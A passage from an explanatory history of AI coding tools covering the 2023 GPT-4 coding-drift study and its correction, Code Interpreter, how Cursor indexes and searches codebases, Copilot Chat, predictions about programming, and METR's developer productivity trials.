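In the same month that Code Interpreter reached subscribers, a study seemed to show that GPT-4 had become much worse at programming. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the versions that OpenAI had released to developers in March and June. They gave each version 50 recent easy LeetCode problems, asked for only the code, and submitted each reply unedited to the site's automatic judge. The judge accepted 52% of the March version's replies and 10% of the June version's.

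The main cause was that the June version put three backticks and the word "python" before its code and three more backticks after it. Chat programs use these marks to format code, but they cause a syntax error in Python. Simon Boehm, a deep learning researcher quoted in Finxter's *No, GPT-4 Doesn’t Get Worse Over Time (FUD Debunked)*, removed the marks and resubmitted the programs.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou did the same in a revised version of their paper:

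| GPT-4 version | Accepted as written | Accepted without the extra text |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 52% | 52% |
| June 2023 | 10% | 70% |

GPT-4 had improved on this measure. The difference is only nine problems out of 50, which is weak evidence of progress but does not suggest a decline.

In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor explained the result by distinguishing what a model can do from what it tends to do, and further tuning easily changes the latter. They agreed that a change in behavior can still do damage. A company whose software passed GPT-4's replies straight to Python would have found in June that most of them no longer ran. The June version also did not follow the instruction to write only code. Chen, Zaharia and Zou were right to report this, but "directly executable" was a poor measure of whether the programs were correct.

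The study also tested whether GPT-4 could identify prime numbers, and its accuracy again seemed to collapse. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that every number in the original test was prime. When they added numbers that weren't, the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime". The March version listed the divisors to try, then gave an answer without doing the divisions. Code Interpreter was plainly better for this sort of question because it could do the divisions with a few lines of Python.

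### An analyst for people who don't program

Mollick thought "Code Interpreter" was a terrible name because the tool might be most useful to people who never write code. Mollick had hardly used Python and had found it annoying to run ChatGPT's programs and deal with the errors, but Code Interpreter took over that work. Mollick wrote that it did in seconds things that had taken weeks to learn during a PhD, with fewer errors than one would expect from a human analyst. Mollick based this impression on a few months of use and did not count the errors.

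Latent Space argued in an essay that Code Interpreter was a big enough advance to count as "GPT 4.5". Part of the argument was that a model can improve by doing more work on each question, as well as by being larger. The essay quoted Noam Brown, who built a champion poker program and found that a little searching during play helped as much as making its prepared strategy a thousand times larger. Code Interpreter also uses more computation on a question when it writes a program, runs it and tries again.

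The other part was that the model seemed better than ordinary GPT-4. Willison suspected special tuning, because what appeared to be its hidden instructions did not explain why it worked so well. According to the essay itself, the claim was hard to test because outside software could not send questions to Code Interpreter automatically. OpenAI later used the name GPT-4.5 for a different model, which reached Plus subscribers in March 2025. But the idea about computation has held up well. In the same month, Willison wrote that o3-mini, a model that reasons at length before it answers, could now use Code Interpreter to write, test and improve its programs.

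People in the Latent Space discussion disagreed about who would benefit most. A participant named Gabriel thought executives would, because they already understood their business and lacked only basic data skills. But Gabriel also pointed out that users have to choose which files to upload before knowing which data matter. Willison compared the tool to an intern who was "both really smart and really stupid" and never gave up. He said experienced programmers could get more out of it because they could judge its abilities more accurately than the model could, but admitted that Mollick, who was not a programmer, had pushed it further than anyone.

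Mollick's success is weak evidence that anybody can analyse data this way. Mollick could not write much Python but had years of training in research, and so knew to object when GPT-4 filled gaps with averages. Somebody without that training would probably have accepted the result, and somebody who couldn't read the code might not have known there was a choice. Mollick recommended checking the results and the process, and called human supervision vital. Some checks don't require any programming. The shop owner could ask how many sales went into the chart and compare the answer with the number of rows in the spreadsheet, which would expose the missing 221 days but not a poor choice of statistical method.

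## Cursor, Copilot Chat and the debate over what programming would become

Code Interpreter could run a program, but neither it nor ordinary ChatGPT had access to the project in a programmer's editor. Copying code in and out of the chat is tolerable for a single script, but a company's project can have thousands of files, and finding the relevant ones is often most of the work.

Several companies tried to solve this in 2023 by moving the chat into the editor. In March, the startup Anysphere launched Cursor, a new editor designed around a language model.

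### How Cursor handled a question

Suppose a programmer at an online shop asks Cursor why refunded orders still count towards the monthly total. With a codebase index, a searchable store of numerical representations of the project's code, Cursor worked roughly like this:

1. Before any question, Cursor split the project's files into pieces, such as single functions.
2. An embedding model turned each piece into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. A server stored the vectors.
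3. When the programmer asked a question, the same model turned the question into a vector, and the server looked for the pieces with the most similar vectors.
4. Cursor put the code of those pieces into the context window together with the question.
5. GPT-4 replied in the chat or proposed an edit, which the programmer could accept or reject.

*How Cursor Indexes Codebases Fast* (Engineer's Codex) describes how Cursor builds its index, and *How Cursor's codebase indexing works* (Bito) describes how Cursor searches it. Both cover later versions, so details may have differed in 2023. But Cursor already had the vectors and the system for keeping them up to date by that October, when co-founder Sualeh Asif wrote about both in *Our problems*.

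A common way to compare two vectors is to scale them to length 1, multiply them number by number and add up the results:

$$\text{similarity} = q_1p_1 + q_2p_2 + \dots + q_np_n$$

Real vectors have hundreds of numbers or more. In an invented example with only two, the question might be (0.8, 0.6) and the function that issues refunds (0.6, 0.8). Their similarity is (0.8 × 0.6) + (0.6 × 0.8) = 0.96. The function that adds up monthly sales, at (0.96, 0.28), scores about 0.94, and one that draws the site's menu, at (−0.6, 0.8), scores 0. Cursor would send GPT-4 the two high-scoring functions and leave out the menu function. Unlike the keyword search in the first SWE-bench experiments, this kind of search can match a question about "money we gave back" to a function called `refund_order`, although they have no words in common.

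GPT-4 might then reply that the monthly total never checks whether an order was refunded, and propose this change:

```diff
 def monthly_total(orders, month):
-    return sum(o.amount for o in orders if o.month == month)
+    return sum(o.amount for o in orders
+               if o.month == month and o.status != "refunded")
```

The editor shows the change as a diff, with the old line in red and the new lines in green. The programmer can accept it without copying anything.

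Cursor also has to update the index as the code changes. It computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of every file, then computes each folder's hash from the hashes inside it, forming a structure called a Merkle tree. If the top hash on the programmer's computer matches the server's, nothing has changed. Otherwise, Cursor follows the mismatches down to the files that differ and updates only those. Cursor later began to reuse indexes from a user's teammates, whose copies of a project are 92% identical on average. According to The Decoder's *Cursor slashes codebase indexing from four hours to 21 seconds*, this made a large project searchable in under half a minute.

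### Where it failed

Code can resemble the question without being relevant to it. The search might return an old version of `monthly_total` that no page in the shop's project uses any more, and GPT-4 could then give a convincing explanation of code that never runs. The real cause might also be in a file that does not mention refunds, such as a nightly job that copies orders into a report before the day's refunds arrive.

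The amount of text GPT-4 could take in at once was also limited. For each request, Asif planned to gather 500,000 tokens from open files, error messages, the edit history and other sources. A second model, called a reranker, would then pick the most relevant 8,000, or 1.6% of the total, to send to GPT-4. A mistake by the reranker could leave out an essential line.

Changes across many files were harder still. To rename the status "refunded" to "returned", for example, the shop's programmer needs to find every place that uses the old word, because one missed file could break the checkout. A similarity search finds only the few best matches. Asif listed edits to whole files and folders among the unsolved problems. The model had to work quickly and change only the necessary parts, and the editor had to show the changes clearly.

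Asif also wanted something like Code Interpreter for large projects, an agent that would search, write and run code, consulting the programmer now and then. In October 2023 Anysphere was still trying to make this work on folders of a few hundred thousand tokens. The list also included finding bugs in the background and predicting the programmer's next 15 minutes of changes.

By 12 October Cursor had indexed 150,000 codebases and stored 1.4 billion vectors, an average of about 9,300 per codebase. These numbers show that people were trying the feature on sizable projects, but they don't measure how often the search found the right code.

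### Why Anysphere built an editor

Cursor is a fork of VS Code, Microsoft's popular code editor. Microsoft publishes the source code on which VS Code is built, so Anysphere could copy and modify it. The founders could instead have written an extension, an add-on that runs inside VS Code, as GitHub had done with Copilot. But an extension can change only the parts of the editor that Microsoft opens to it. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Cursor Team*, co-founder Michael Truell said they expected better models to completely change how people build software, and did not want those limits to hold them back.

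This confidence came from GPT-4. The founders had been working on narrower tools, including one for financial professionals who write code in notebooks. When they got early access to GPT-4 at the end of 2022, the improvement seemed so large that they concluded all programming would eventually go through such models. In the same interview, Asif also recalled being frustrated that models kept improving while Copilot stayed the same.

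That complaint was fair in 2022 but soon out of date, because GitHub announced a chat version of Copilot the same month Cursor launched. An extension was probably good enough for chat alone. A separate editor made more sense for later features such as Cursor Tab, which predicts the programmer's next edit and can jump to another part of the file to make it.

In October 2023 Anysphere announced that it had raised $8 million in a round led by the OpenAI Startup Fund, bringing its total to $11 million. McKay, in *Anysphere Raises $8M to Build Cursor, an AI-Powered IDE*, put its revenue at $1 million a year and warned of steep competition. In *We Raised $8M from OpenAI*, the company imagined an editor that would make it impossible to write bugs and turn a 50-line rough outline into a 2,000-line change. It thought its tool might write most of the world's software within a few years.

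SpaceX completed its purchase of Anysphere on 14 August 2026 (Cursor, 2026). The all-stock deal was worth $60 billion, according to *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official* (Dina, 2026). By the time of the sale, Cursor had grown from an editor into a set of coding agents. It was renamed Grok Build on 30 November, according to *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026).

### Copilot X and Copilot Chat

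On 22 March, GitHub (2023) announced a group of planned features called Copilot X. They included help with terminal commands, answers about documentation, and automatic descriptions of pull requests (proposed changes to a shared project). The main one was Copilot Chat, which ran inside VS Code and Microsoft's older editor, Visual Studio. It could explain code, write tests and suggest fixes. It had access to the code the programmer had typed and the error messages on the screen, so the programmer no longer had to paste them in.

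GitHub was slower to bring the rest of the project into the chat. GitHub's *Universe 2023* (2023) announced that Copilot Chat would be generally released in December and that Copilot Enterprise, which would connect the chat to all of an organisation's code on GitHub, would follow in February 2024. Microsoft owns both GitHub and VS Code, so GitHub had less reason than Anysphere to worry about VS Code's limits on extensions.

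Google announced Project IDX, a browser-based editor with built-in AI. Meta released Code Llama, a code model that people could download and connect to the editor they already used.

### What people thought would happen to programming

In "The End of Programming", published in the January 2023 issue of *Communications of the ACM* shortly before these tools appeared, Matt Welsh predicted that people would stop writing most software. Welsh, a former Harvard computer science professor who was running an AI startup, expected trained models to replace most programs and AI to write the few simple ones that people still needed. He based this on how quickly systems such as Copilot and the image generator DALL-E had improved, and on the fact that most programmers had already stopped thinking about the hardware their code ran on.

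Cursor and Copilot Chat are evidence for only the smaller part of this forecast. They produced ordinary source code that people could read, test and keep. Welsh's larger claim was that a business would have the model do its billing directly, instead of asking it to write a billing program. The coding tools of 2023 did not do that.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, made a related point on Twitter that January: "The hottest new programming language is English". By then, people were getting ChatGPT to do new things just by rewording their requests. The remark describes chat-based coding well, but an English request, like the earlier one about duplicate rows, can have several meanings, unlike a line of Python.

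GitHub adopted the same idea in November, when it called natural language "the new universal programming language". But it expected the programmer to stay in charge. Its planned Copilot Workspace would read an issue and propose a plan, which the programmer could edit before the model changed any code. In May GitHub's chief executive, Thomas Dohmke (2023), had built an app with Copilot X in 18 minutes on stage in Rio de Janeiro. He told the audience that daily distractions use up a developer's finite energy.

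GitHub's main evidence was its Copilot experiment, which found a 55.8% time saving. The company also said that developers often write code for only about two hours a day. Saving 55.8% of two hours frees only about 67 minutes, or 14% of an eight-hour day, even if the result holds for all code. That limit gave GitHub a good reason to move beyond code completion.

James Somers, a programmer and writer, gave a more personal account in "A Coder Considers the Waning Days of the Craft", published in the *New Yorker* that November. He was working on a project with a friend who knew much less about programming, and they needed a command to print random lines from a dictionary file. While Somers was still searching the web and trying things out, the friend got working code from GPT-4. Somers concluded that knowledge built up over many years was losing its value, but expected the curiosity and persistence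 behind it to remain useful. One anecdote is weak evidence for a change in a whole profession, but it does explain why experienced programmers felt the change so strongly, since they used to know obscure commands that others didn't.

Stack Overflow, the question-and-answer site for programmers, surveyed about 90,000 people in May 2023. It found that 44% already used AI tools in their work and another 26% planned to start soon. Among these two groups, 42% trusted the accuracy of the output, including about 3% who trusted it highly. These answers suggest that most programmers treated the output as a draft to check. Distrust has grown since then. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 46% said they distrusted the accuracy of AI tools, up from 27% in 2023.

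### METR's trial

Nearly all of these views relied on people's impressions of how much AI was helping them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) tested how accurate such impressions are. For the trial, METR recruited 16 developers who had worked for an average of five years on their open-source projects, which averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

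The developers listed 246 real bugs and features they wanted to work on, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour, so, unlike in the Copilot experiment, nobody earned more by rushing.

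| | Effect of AI on time per task |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 39% less |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast beforehand | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

If a task would have taken 100 minutes without AI, the developers expected it to take 76 with AI. It took 119, and afterwards they believed it had taken about 80. They were free to ignore the AI whenever they thought it wouldn't help, so the slowdown means they often misjudged when to use it.

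The study had only 16 developers, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% more time. The evidence for a slowdown is therefore weaker than the evidence that the developers misjudged their speed, since they believed they had saved a fifth of their time, which is well outside that interval. Inexperience with Cursor doesn't seem to explain the slowdown, because the 44% who had used it before slowed down about as much as the others.

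Screen recordings and interviews suggest better explanations. The developers accepted less than 44% of what the AI generated, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. They slowed down more on tasks they knew well. They also reported that the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the project, which no codebase index can supply. Becker and colleagues warn that they had too little data to be sure of any single cause. They also think AI could well speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code, where the programmer has less of an advantage.

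The trial is a strong reason to distrust self-reported gains, including many of the enthusiastic accounts from 2023, but it casts much less doubt on the forecasts because they were about better models.

In METR's follow-up, developers were reluctant to work without AI. One admitted to holding back tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Another finished none of the tasks that had to be done by hand. Some worked on something else while an agent ran, which made their time hard to measure. METR also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people.

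METR has since tried methods that do not require anyone to give up AI. METR (2026) collected 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members using the coding agent Claude Code, and had a language model estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. The estimates implied that the staff were between 1.5 and 13 times as fast on the tasks they gave to the agent. That range is too wide to be much use, and people tend to give an agent the tasks it does well.

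METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026 and asked about the value of their work as well as its speed, because people also end up using AI for quick tasks that hardly matter. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of value. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

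In a November 2026 pilot, METR went back to timing people on a fixed task, this time making a program for training AI models run faster. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports that participants randomly assigned Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those assigned the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Everyone had an AI model, so METR avoided the problem of people refusing to work without one, but the pilot cannot show how long the task would have taken without AI.
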